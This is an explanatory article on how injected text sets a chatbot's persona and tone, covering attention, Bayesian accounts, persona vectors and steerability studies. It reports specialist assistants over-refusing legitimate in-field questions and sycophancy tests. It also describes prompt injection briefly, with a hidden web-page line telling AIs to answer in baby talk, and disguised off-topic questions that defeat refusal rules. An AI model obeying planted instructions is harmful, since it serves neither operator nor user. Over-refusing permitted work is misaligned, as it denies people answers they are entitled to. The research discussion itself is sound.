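# Steering a chatbot's persona and tone with injected text: how it works, where it fails and how it drifts

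## What is a chatbot's persona, and how does injected text reach the model?

A chatbot's persona is the consistent pattern of identity, traits and manner in its replies, such as what it calls itself, how warm or blunt it sounds, and whether it makes jokes. Training gives each chat model a default persona, which in most commercial products is a polite and helpful assistant. Injected text can change that persona. It is any text that someone other than the current speaker adds to a model's input to shape its replies, including a company's hidden instructions or a preference that the user saved months ago and has since forgotten. For example, OpenAI's text generation guide for developers adds the instruction "Talk like a pirate" to a question about semicolons in JavaScript. The model should then answer the question correctly in a pirate's voice.

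A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Its weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The model uses these weights to compute, from a sequence of tokens, a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. The model's context is everything it reads before producing a reply. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the context window limits the combined length of the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes out before replying. For GPT-4o, an older model, the limit is 128,000 tokens.

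A chat model keeps no memory from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for its Claude models. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which a developer's software calls a model.) The conversation seems continuous because the application sends the whole history and the persona text again with every new message. Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers, which saves the developer some work, but the model still processes the earlier tokens and OpenAI still bills for them. Storage also doesn't always preserve the persona. When a developer links a new OpenAI request to a stored reply, the instructions from the earlier request drop out of the context unless the application sends them again.

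### One request, assembled

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield Invoicing, runs a terse and formal support assistant on another company's model. A customer has asked one question, received an answer and now asks a second. The application sends this:

| Role marker | Text | Written by | On the customer's screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | You are the support assistant for Larkfield Invoicing. Write formal English. Use at most three sentences. Do not use greetings, emoji or exclamation marks. Refer refund requests to the billing form. | Larkfield | No |
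| System | Saved user preference: I am new to accounting. Explain technical terms. | The customer, weeks earlier | Only in the settings menu |
| User | hi! invoice 1043 has the wrong VAT rate, can you help? | The customer | Yes |
| Assistant | Open the invoice, select Edit and correct the rate under Tax. VAT is value added tax, which a business adds to its prices and pays to the state. Save the invoice to produce a corrected copy. | The model, in the previous call | Yes |
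| User | thanks!! how do i send it to the client again? | The customer, just now | Yes |

The customer sees a short chat, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which the new question makes up ten of roughly a hundred words. Special markers show where each message starts and ends and identify its role. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

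Companies label the roles differently. The system prompt, in the top row, is a set of instructions placed before the conversation in a slot the model is trained to prioritize. OpenAI calls the equivalent in its API a developer message. In the format for its openly downloadable gpt-oss models, it keeps the "system" label for technical settings such as the model's knowledge cutoff. Text labeled "assistant" may not have come from the model. Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant messages themselves, so an operator can open a conversation with invented replies that already have the right voice.

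Resending everything costs money and reduces the persona text's share of each request as the conversation grows. Suppose the persona text is 500 tokens long and each exchange averages 300. The first request is almost all persona text. The fortieth also carries 39 earlier exchanges, or 11,700 tokens, so the persona text makes up only about 4 per cent of the total. Across all forty requests, the application has sent 20,000 tokens of persona text and 234,000 of history. Providers lower the bill with prompt caching, which reuses the work already done on an unchanged opening. Adding even one sentence to the system prompt loses the saving for everything after it, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*.

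### Who can add text

In its own apps, the provider, the company that trains and serves the model, puts its text first. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a system prompt opens every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Much of the prompt concerns tone and style. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells the model to use a warm tone and short, direct sentences, not to swear unless the person asks it to or swears a lot, and not to use the words "genuinely" and "honestly". For each current model, Anthropic publishes one core version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others.

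Operators, the businesses and developers who build products on a provider's model, write their own system prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells them that even one sentence assigning a role makes a difference. To maintain a character over time, Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* recommends defining the role and personality in the system prompt and listing common situations with the expected reply to each. Its example is AcmeBot, an assistant for a fictional technology firm, which is given a set answer to questions about the firm's intellectual property. The 2025 edition of this advice also recommended starting the model's reply with a tag, such as the character's name in brackets, especially in long conversations. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject requests that start the reply this way, and Anthropic now suggests putting reminders in the user's turn instead.

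Users can inject text in several ways, though they don't write all of it themselves. OpenAI wrote the text behind ChatGPT's personality presets, which users choose from a menu. The current presets, besides the default, are Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, and changing the preset affects all chats, including those already under way. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes finer settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. Users who want their own wording can save custom instructions of up to 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* is inconsistent about whether an edit affects existing conversations or only future ones. Claude's apps have similar features called "user preferences" and "styles".

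Text injected from memory is harder to attribute to anyone. Chat products can keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so a remark the user made in passing may become a standing instruction. OpenAI says a saved memory that favours serious, professional replies may override a preset or make its traits less visible.

Text can also be added partway through a conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 mentions a "long_conversation_reminder", which the company appends to the user's message to help the model keep to its instructions. Users can type imitations of such notices, so Anthropic also uses the prompt to instruct the model to treat tagged text in the user's turn with caution. On recent Claude models, operators can instead insert a new system message mid-conversation, and Anthropic lists changing the persona as one use. One variant lasts a single turn, so that repeated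 reminders do not accumulate.

The last channel is text written by third parties. When a model searches the web or opens a file, that text enters its context and may contain instructions. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows those instructions even though neither the operator nor the user gave them. For instance, a web page could contain a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to answer in baby talk. Anthropic therefore tells developers to put retrieved documents in tool results and never in system messages. Training sets an order of priority among all these channels.

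### Persona, tone and task

Larkfield's system prompt combines several kinds of instruction. "You are the support assistant" sets an identity, which is part of the persona. The requirement for formal English and the ban on exclamation marks set the tone, which is the manner of a reply rather than its content. Sending refund requests to a form is a task instruction, which would apply equally to an assistant with a different persona and tone.

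OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises operators to keep text about how the agent responds separate from text about what it must do. But two of the guide's sample personality prompts also include rules about the work. The "Efficient" prompt forbids adding features that the user has not requested, and the "Fact-Based" prompt requires citations after a web search.

ChatGPT's presets are meant to set the tone of conversational answers, but not of every type of output. A user who has chosen Friendly and asks for Python code should get ordinary code, and a requested email should follow the user's instructions and the context instead of the preset. In conversational answers, a preset can change the content as well as the tone. When OpenAI's sample replies address whether ants farm fungi, the default version explains how the ants protect their crop from pests. The Efficient version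 leaves that out, and the Cynical one adds a jibe about people who cannot keep a houseplant alive. A request for brevity concerns manner, but the reader also ends up with fewer facts. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since its descriptions of reduced warmth and reduced enthusiasm both specify the same length and completeness as before.

### Text compared with training

The older way to change how a model talks is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights. It requires example replies or a way to score replies, as well as computing time and testing afterwards. It also requires access to the weights, or a provider willing to run the training for a customer. Injected text needs only a settings menu or a few lines of code, and it takes effect with the next request. However, the operator pays for the persona text again in every request, whereas a fine-tuned model can keep its way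 of talking without such text in its context.

Text is also easier to undo than fine-tuning. Deleting the persona prompt removes it from the next request, although replies written under the old persona stay in the history the model reads. Undoing a fine-tune requires restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights or training again.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a persona shaped by both methods. ChatGPT used to have a "Nerdy" preset, with a system prompt that called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI also trained its models to follow the preset well, using a reward signal that scored their replies. The signal turned out to favour metaphors with goblins and other creatures. The preset accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the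 same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

OpenAI withdrew the preset in March 2026, but the habit stayed in the weights. GPT-5.5, which never had the preset, used the creature words more than its predecessor did, because its training had begun before the company found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the developer prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users remove it. This is the company's own reconstruction, based on tracked word frequencies and an audit of rewards rather than a comparison with a model retrained without the reward. It does show that a commercial preset may depend on training as well as text, since OpenAI had already trained the model to respond to the words in the prompt.

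### Two kinds of drift

Persona drift is an unrequested change in a chatbot's persona during a conversation. This excludes the spread of goblins from one release to the next, as well as a chatbot joking because a customer asked it to. The definition still covers two different things that are easy to confuse.

A prompted persona, one set by injected text, can fade. Larkfield's assistant might begin in short, formal sentences but drift back towards the model's default style, so that by the fortieth reply it opens with "Great question!" and runs to five paragraphs. This can happen even though the system prompt is still at the start of every request.

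The default persona, which the model learns in training, can also shift during a conversation. Someone might talk for hours about loneliness or whether machines have feelings with a chatbot that has no special instructions, and find that it has stopped speaking like an even-tempered assistant and started speaking like a devoted companion. This shift can't be explained by persona text losing its influence, because the chatbot was given none.

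Prompted-persona drift moves the model toward its default persona, while default-persona drift moves it away. A transcript alone may not show which has happened, because growing warmth could be either, depending on what the system prompt asked for and how the model behaves without one. Consumer apps also make the default persona harder to identify, because they add their own system prompts. Part of what a Claude user takes for the model's natural warmth comes from a line in Anthropic's system prompt, so observing the default persona by itself requires calling the model through the API with no system prompt.

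## Why does added text change how a model speaks if its weights stay the same?

A language model with fixed weights is a fixed function that takes the context and returns the probability of each possible next token, written p(next token | context). Adding a system prompt changes the context, so the same function can return different probabilities, just as squaring turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9.

Small changes in these probabilities add up because the model produces one token at a time. Without a system prompt, the reply to the first message from Larkfield's customer will probably start with "Hi" or "Sure". When Larkfield's instructions come first, a plain verb such as "Open" becomes more likely. Once the software has picked "Open", that word becomes part of the context, and the sentence will probably continue in the same businesslike tone. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell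 and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. A persona prompt can send the reply down one branch early, and the words already written help keep it there.

### How prompt tokens affect the reply

Almost all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer tokens affect one another through a calculation called attention:

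1. Each token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position.
2. The model multiplies each vector by three matrices of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values hold the content to pass on.
3. At each position, the model compares the query with the key of every position up to and including its own. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so a good match gets a high score.
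4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
5. The output for the position is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

In one line, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row. d_k is the number of entries in each key, and dividing by its square root stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. M is the mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of any later position so that its share becomes zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the mask in the formula, while Vaswani and colleagues describe it in words.

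An example with invented numbers shows how one prompt word changes the output. The context is "formal", "hi" and "!", and their attention scores at the last position are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives "formal" a share of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. If each value were a single number, +1 for "formal" and −1 for the others, the output would be about +0.57. Without "formal", the same matrices would give −1.

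Real models run many such calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and then pass the vector at each position through another network. The 2017 design stacked six layers on its output side, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A persona prompt can therefore affect the reply both directly and indirectly. Each new token can draw on the prompt's own positions and on the user's question, whose vectors already carry information from the prompt. Text the user types later can't change how the model processed the system prompt, which is why providers can cache that work. But because the attention shares add up to 1, the share that goes to the prompt depends on everything else in the context.

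### Comparison with a change of weights

The mathematics of attention also allows an exact comparison between prompting and retraining. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer that feeds a network whose first weight matrix is W. Call the vector that reaches the network z without the prompt and z_C with it. The prompt changes the result of the multiplication from Wz to Wz_C. The model would get the same result without the prompt if its weights changed by

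$$\Delta W=\frac{W(z_C-z)\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z\rVert^{2}}$$

because multiplying this patch by z gives W(z_C − z), which is exactly the missing difference. It is also the smallest patch that will do the job.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to complete modern models and tested it on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. One of their prompts asked for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of "a slightly annoyed robot". They removed the prompt, patched the weights afresh before every token and compared the patched model with the prompted one on the same text. In 32-bit arithmetic, both chose the same token every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable form of the patch raised that to 100 per cent.

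The weight patch equivalent to a prompt is valid only for one token after one particular history, whereas fine-tuning makes a single change that applies to every input. The patch is also only a description of the result, since, as Dherin and colleagues point out, the hardware never computes it in ordinary use. The equivalence shows how a prompt can imitate a change of weights, but it would hold equally for a network with random weights, so it doesn't explain why the words "annoyed robot" should produce grumpy sentences.

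### Inference about who is speaking

Added text changes how a model speaks because of how the model was trained. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text by many writers. A solicitor's letter and a teenager's forum post continue differently, so predicting well depends on using clues about the writer, and a system prompt supplies such clues.

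Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this idea into mathematical form. They wanted to know why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" goes on with "Polish", although nobody trained it for that task. In their account, the model infers a hidden concept behind the text, here the pattern of a name followed by a nationality, and predicts accordingly. If the hidden thing is a character c from some list of possible speakers, the formula becomes

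$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{c}p(\text{next}\mid c,\text{context})\;p(c\mid\text{context})$$

The prediction is an average over characters, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, that probability, p(c | context), is proportional to p(c), the character's prior probability, times p(context | c), the probability of the text if that character is speaking.

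Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two characters, a formal one with a prior probability of 0.1 and the default with a prior of 0.9. Larkfield's system prompt is 99 times more likely to appear in a text where the formal character speaks than in one where the default does. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 for the formal character and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the default. The formal character's posterior probability is therefore 9.9/10.8, or 11/12. If the default opens 60 per cent of its replies with "Hi!" and the formal character 1 per cent, the prompt lowers the chance of that opening from about 54 per cent to about 6 per cent.

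In this example, the default character still has a probability of 1/12, so we should expect an occasional cheerful "Hi!" even though the prompt has worked. Later text also counts as evidence. If the next reply is one that the formal character is three times as likely as the default to write, the odds in favour of the formal character rise from 11:1 to 33:1. A chatty reply would lower them.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model that perfectly matches its training text will infer the right concept as examples accumulate, if the concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. Their proof assumes that hidden Markov models, a simple kind of statistical process, generated the text, and they ran their experiments on a small artificial dataset of that kind. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that transformers trained on other artificial tasks came close to the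 exact Bayesian prediction, which can be calculated for those tasks. Neither paper covers personas or commercial chat models.

Shanahan and colleagues apply a similar picture to dialogue, mainly for base models, which have only been pre-trained. They compare the model to an improvising performer who starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the scene develops. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object has not settled on one. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A persona prompt likewise narrows the range of characters without necessarily reducing it to one.

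A commercial assistant has also been through post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), these stages refine one character from the repertoire, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. In the terms of the example, post-training would give the default its high prior. It also teaches the model to obey instructions, so a sentence in the system prompt probably has more force than it would as a clue about a document. For example, OpenAI trained its models to follow its Nerdy preset. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

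The closest test of the Bayesian account on personas comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and personas that it rarely shows by default, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would make a certain statement and the assistant answers in character. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer a new question the same way. Their equation is

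$$\log(\text{odds of the persona})=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where b represents the prior, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes additional examples count for less. The equation predicts an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid switch and then a plateau. The model followed such curves for all five personas. They also applied activation steering, which means changing a model's internal numerical state while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Steering added a roughly constant amount to the log odds, as a different prior would. Across the five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

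This is good evidence that the equation describes the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because an S-curve with several adjustable parameters could also fit a system that works differently. The context also held dozens of sample answers, whereas a typical system prompt describes the persona in a few sentences.

### Personas in the model's internal state

As a model processes text, every layer produces vectors of numbers called activations, which change with each input even though the weights don't. Researchers can look in an open model's activations for something that corresponds to a character. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to find a trait in the activations.

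*Persona Matters* (2026) sets out a version of the recipe. For a trait such as sarcasm, the researcher writes one set of system prompts that call for it and another that call for its opposite, five of each. The model answers the same 20 questions under both sets. The persona vector is the average activation over the sarcastic replies minus the average over the sincere ones:

$$v_{\text{trait}}=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{with opposite}}$$

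Because the questions are the same, much of what the activations have in common cancels out, and the difference points in the direction of the trait. Projecting any other activation onto this direction gives a score for how strongly the trait is present.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to whole characters. They prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a hive. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, from five system prompts and 240 questions. They used another model to judge whether each reply was in character, then averaged the activations over the replies that passed. They did this separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

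These vectors have thousands of dimensions, but they vary mainly along a few. Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then repeats this for directions at right angles to those already found. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variance among the roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between them. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of it, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other.

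The default persona lay almost at the consultant end of the first component. With the distance between the most extreme roles on each component scaled to 1, it was 0.03 from that end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the other components the researchers checked. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average of the role vectors. The axis points in much the same direction as the first component, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default persona. That position changes during conversations.

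A prompted persona can therefore be near the default or far from it. Larkfield's terse support assistant is presumably near, and a pirate is far. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, links this distance to the likelihoods in the Bayesian account. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarized news articles in one sentence under 22 prompts such as "You are a librarian" or "You are a pirate". G. calculated the ratio of each summary's probability under its own persona prompt to its probability under the default persona. The persona prompt made little difference for the librarian but made the pirate's summaries far more probable. Across the 22 personas, the logarithm of this ratio correlated at 0.73 with the distance between the persona's activations and the default's. When the model read in-character text without the persona prompt, it gave the first words low probabilities and later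 words higher ones, as it would if it were revising a guess about the writer. G. presents the Bayesian reading as a hypothesis, because correlations do not identify the computation behind them.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the Assistant Axis affects behaviour, so Lu and colleagues kept the prompts the same and steered the activations along it. They chose 50 roles near the default, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still identified themselves as AI. When told to be a debugger, Qwen gave its own name and its developer's. When steered away from the default, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Qwen tended to invent human biographies, while Gemma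 tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Steering towards the default made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. How fully a model adopts a prompted persona thus depends partly on where its activations lie along this axis.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the role-play transcripts through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical components. But the chat version had written those transcripts, so this shows only that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, not that it would have produced them. A second test avoids this problem by having base versions of Gemma and Llama complete openings such as "My job is to" while steered towards the default end of the axis. The steered completions mentioned more helping professions, such as therapist and consultant,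 and fewer religious callings. Post-training apparently built the default persona on human characters already in the model and added the AI identity later.

### Limits of the internal evidence

In 18,777 ordinary assistant replies, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably relates to the content and grammar of the replies. These figures measure variance in activations, not the share of a model's behaviour that comes from its persona, since a small change in the right direction can have a large effect, as the steering tests show.

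A vector averaged over finished replies also mixes the persona with its vocabulary, so part of a pirate vector may reflect only the pirate words in the replies. Taking the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, avoids this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses both readings for traits such as sycophancy, treating the early one as a measure of the context and the late one as a measure of what the reply expresses. Neither shows how a model follows a narrow instruction on tone, such as Larkfield's ban on exclamation marks, which may matter at only one or two points in a reply.

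The method assumes that a persona is a straight line in activation space. Lu and colleagues think this assumption is probably flawed for the default persona, some of which may exist only in the weights. They also didn't study frontier models or models that reason at length before replying, so the map of personas may look different in the products most people use.

The Bayesian account also has a gap, because nobody knows what prior a pre-trained model has over personas. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a model's internal state as a mixture of three persona vectors while statements from one of the personas accumulate in the context. By the end, the coefficient for the matching persona averaged 0.96, where 1 would be a complete match. That looks like a posterior probability settling on one character, but without a known prior there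 is no correct posterior to compare it with.

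## How much of a persona can text set, and what does it leave untouched?

Text controls some parts of a persona much better than others. A system prompt usually gets the layout and length it asks for, and it easily changes how a model describes itself. It often fails to make a model turn down a question, write like a child or get a sum wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, measured several of these targets on the same five open models. Ordinary prompting gave these results:

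| Model | Format rules met | Reading-level error (school grades) | Off-topic questions refused, plain / disguised | Maths correct, as strong / weak student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 2.8 | 66% / 35% | 91% / 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 67% | 3.4 | 33% / 45% | 93% / 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 2.7 | 52% / 18% | 95% / 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 1.7 | 18% / 1% | 84% / 43% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 79% | 3.1 | 50% / 14% | 89% / 19% |

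These models are small by current standards, and the best commercial ones may well do better.

### From format to knowledge

Format and length are the easiest things to set with text because they rarely conflict with being helpful. Even so, the models missed between a fifth and just over a third of the instructions in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

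Tone shifts in the requested direction, but often not far enough. Dong and colleagues asked the models to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, then scored the reading level of the replies with a formula based on sentence length and syllables. The replies were off by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades on average, and were usually too advanced.

A rule about one word, such as a ban on "sorry", works like a format rule. Getting a particular choice of words by describing it is harder. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people saw a headline and a target version of it, and had five attempts to make a model turn the headline into the target. They could not use the target's words in their prompts. Results were poor across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Operators face a similar problem when they have a voice in mind and can only describe it.

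Stated traits are much easier to change. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, wrote system prompts that listed principles such as "I like pushing people around". They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. They tested six models on 32 traits and opinions, in both directions, and defined a steerability index:

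$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{distance to the extreme before}-\text{distance to the extreme after}}{\text{distance between the two extremes}}$$

Suppose a model gives the agreeable answer 80 per cent of the time without a prompt. A prompt that raises this to 100 per cent scores about 0.2, and one that lowers it to 10 per cent scores about 0.7. With a single statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Part of this gap arises because the scores measure change from the unprompted baseline, so a model that can fall by 0.56 can rise by at most 0.44. The sum of the two scores, 0.78 of the full range, is a fairer measure. Dong and colleagues used this sum for their newer set of models and found 0.60 to 0.83 with one statement and 0.85 to 0.93 with five.

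Models follow persona instructions less reliably under pressure. Dong and colleagues gave five models specialist roles, such as medical assistant, and told them to refuse questions outside those roles. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18 per cent of plain off-topic questions and 1 per cent of those written to trick it into answering. Disguising the question lowered the refusal rate in four of the five models.

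A prompt often changes a model's identity only in part. Lu and colleagues found that when the assigned role is close to the default persona, the model can take it on while still calling itself an AI.

Knowledge is the hardest thing for a persona prompt to change. When Dong and colleagues prompted the Qwen models to answer primary-school maths problems as a weak student, the models still got 88 to 95 per cent right, almost the same as when they played a strong one. Llama and Olmo imitated a weak student better. Naming an expert doesn't add knowledge either. The prompt "You are a tax lawyer" gives a model no new tax law, though an operator can supply the rules by pasting them into the context.

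Dong and colleagues also tested why the harder targets fail. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, z, which it then converts into a probability. They calculated the scores twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerated the difference:

$$z_{\text{new}}=z_{\text{persona}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{persona}}-z_{\text{default}})$$

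With α at 0, this is ordinary prompting. Raising α to 1 cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy when playing a weak student from 91 to 31.5 per cent, and raising it to 2 cut it to 11 per cent. So the prompt was already moving the model toward the persona, but too weakly to overcome its trained habit of answering correctly. Format instructions worked best with α between 0.5 and 1, while tasks that conflict with being helpful needed 1 to 2. These ranges support the ordering from easy to hard better than the raw percentages do, because each benchmark has its own scale.

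### What a personality questionnaire can show

Much of the research on prompted personas uses questionnaires written for people. Most measure the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model reads a statement such as "I am the life of the party" and rates how well it fits.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) first checked whether personality test scores are meaningful for a language model. They tested reliability (whether answers to similar questions agree) and validity (whether the test measures what it is supposed to). One validity check compared scores on matching traits from two different questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.82 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.00 for the base version, so a coherent profile seems to depend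 on post-training.

They then wrote prompts from 104 adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to set each trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Setting all five traits at once was harder, especially for small models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 8B, an early Google model, rose by 1.75 points between the lowest and highest settings when the prompt set only that trait, but by only 0.64 when it set all five. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, prompted six models with high and low versions of each trait and found that the models differed markedly in how they expressed them.

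A questionnaire can therefore show that a model has registered a persona prompt, and roughly how strongly, but not that the model has a disposition that will govern its other behaviour. After a prompt describes it as "extremely talkative", a model can agree that it is the life of the party based only on how English speakers use the word "talkative".

To meet this objection, Serapio-García and colleagues had four large models write social media posts under the same personality prompts, and used software to rate the personality expressed in the text. The requested trait levels correlated with these ratings at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Questionnaire scores also predicted the ratings better than they do for people, with an average correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.38. That comparison is skewed in the models' favor because the same adjectives had shaped both the questionnaire answers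 and the posts, and the prompts covered the whole range of each trait. The posts show that a personality prompt affects free writing as well as multiple-choice answers, but the software was still rating only language. For example, posts by a highly neurotic persona often contained words such as "hate" and "depressed".

### Does the prompt change behaviour or only manner?

A model's decisions are a stricter test of its persona. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be agreeable and tested them for sycophancy. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They also prompted for strong self-control and measured risk-taking with a card game.

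The researchers then tried to predict from the results whether the persona prompt had been present. Self-descriptions were a strong predictor. For agreeableness, the regression coefficient was 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation in the self-reported trait multiplied the odds that the persona was on by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. Coefficients varied a little across three styles of prompt, from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy and from −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. With the persona prompt, the models called themselves agreeable or self-controlled but made much the same choices as before.

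This is strong evidence against relying on a model's description of itself, but weaker evidence that prompts can't change behaviour. The prompts listed trait words and didn't include an instruction to give way to the user. The expected link between agreeableness and sycophancy also comes from studies of people, and an agreeable person could politely keep their view on a moral dilemma.

Prompts that name the behaviour work better. Olmo's maths score fell from 89 to 19 per cent when the prompt described a weak student instead of a strong one, so the prompt affected more than its manner. A fuller description may also help. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) reports that persona text based on a structured personality interview predicted personality-related behaviour in simulations.

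*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks its default persona prefers. The experimenters then steered the model along this direction while prompts assigned it six other personas. On average, the model chose a given task with a probability of about 0.05 when steered against it and about 0.95 when steered towards it. The prompted personas thus seem to use the same internal mechanism for choosing as the default persona. On open-ended questions, the same steering appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, which suggests that the prompt had changed what this mechanism favours. The paper also considers the possibility that the direction instead tracks obedience to the persona prompt.

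Injected text can therefore change more than a chatbot's surface style, but a trait word doesn't reliably make it decide as a person with that trait would, so it's better for operators to describe the conduct they want. For Larkfield, "Do not promise a refund, even if the customer says a colleague agreed to it" would probably work better than "Be firm".

### Side effects on the first reply

A persona prompt can change things the operator wanted to keep. The most common risk for a specialist assistant is refusing questions it should answer. When Dong and colleagues prompted Qwen 2.5 7B to answer only questions in one field, it accepted just 53 per cent of the questions in that field. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99 per cent but, as the table shows, also accepted most off-topic questions. Neither model was a usable specialist, and a test with only off-topic questions would have made Qwen look better.

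Strengthening the persona by setting α to 2 reduced Llama's acceptance of legitimate questions to 44 per cent, and its maths accuracy when playing a strong student from 83.5 to 65.5 per cent. Four of the five models also followed format instructions less well than they did with ordinary prompting.

Prompting for one trait can also change others. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the prompt for self-control lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, and raised conscientiousness more than it raised self-control. An operator who asks for a disciplined assistant may therefore also make it less agreeable.

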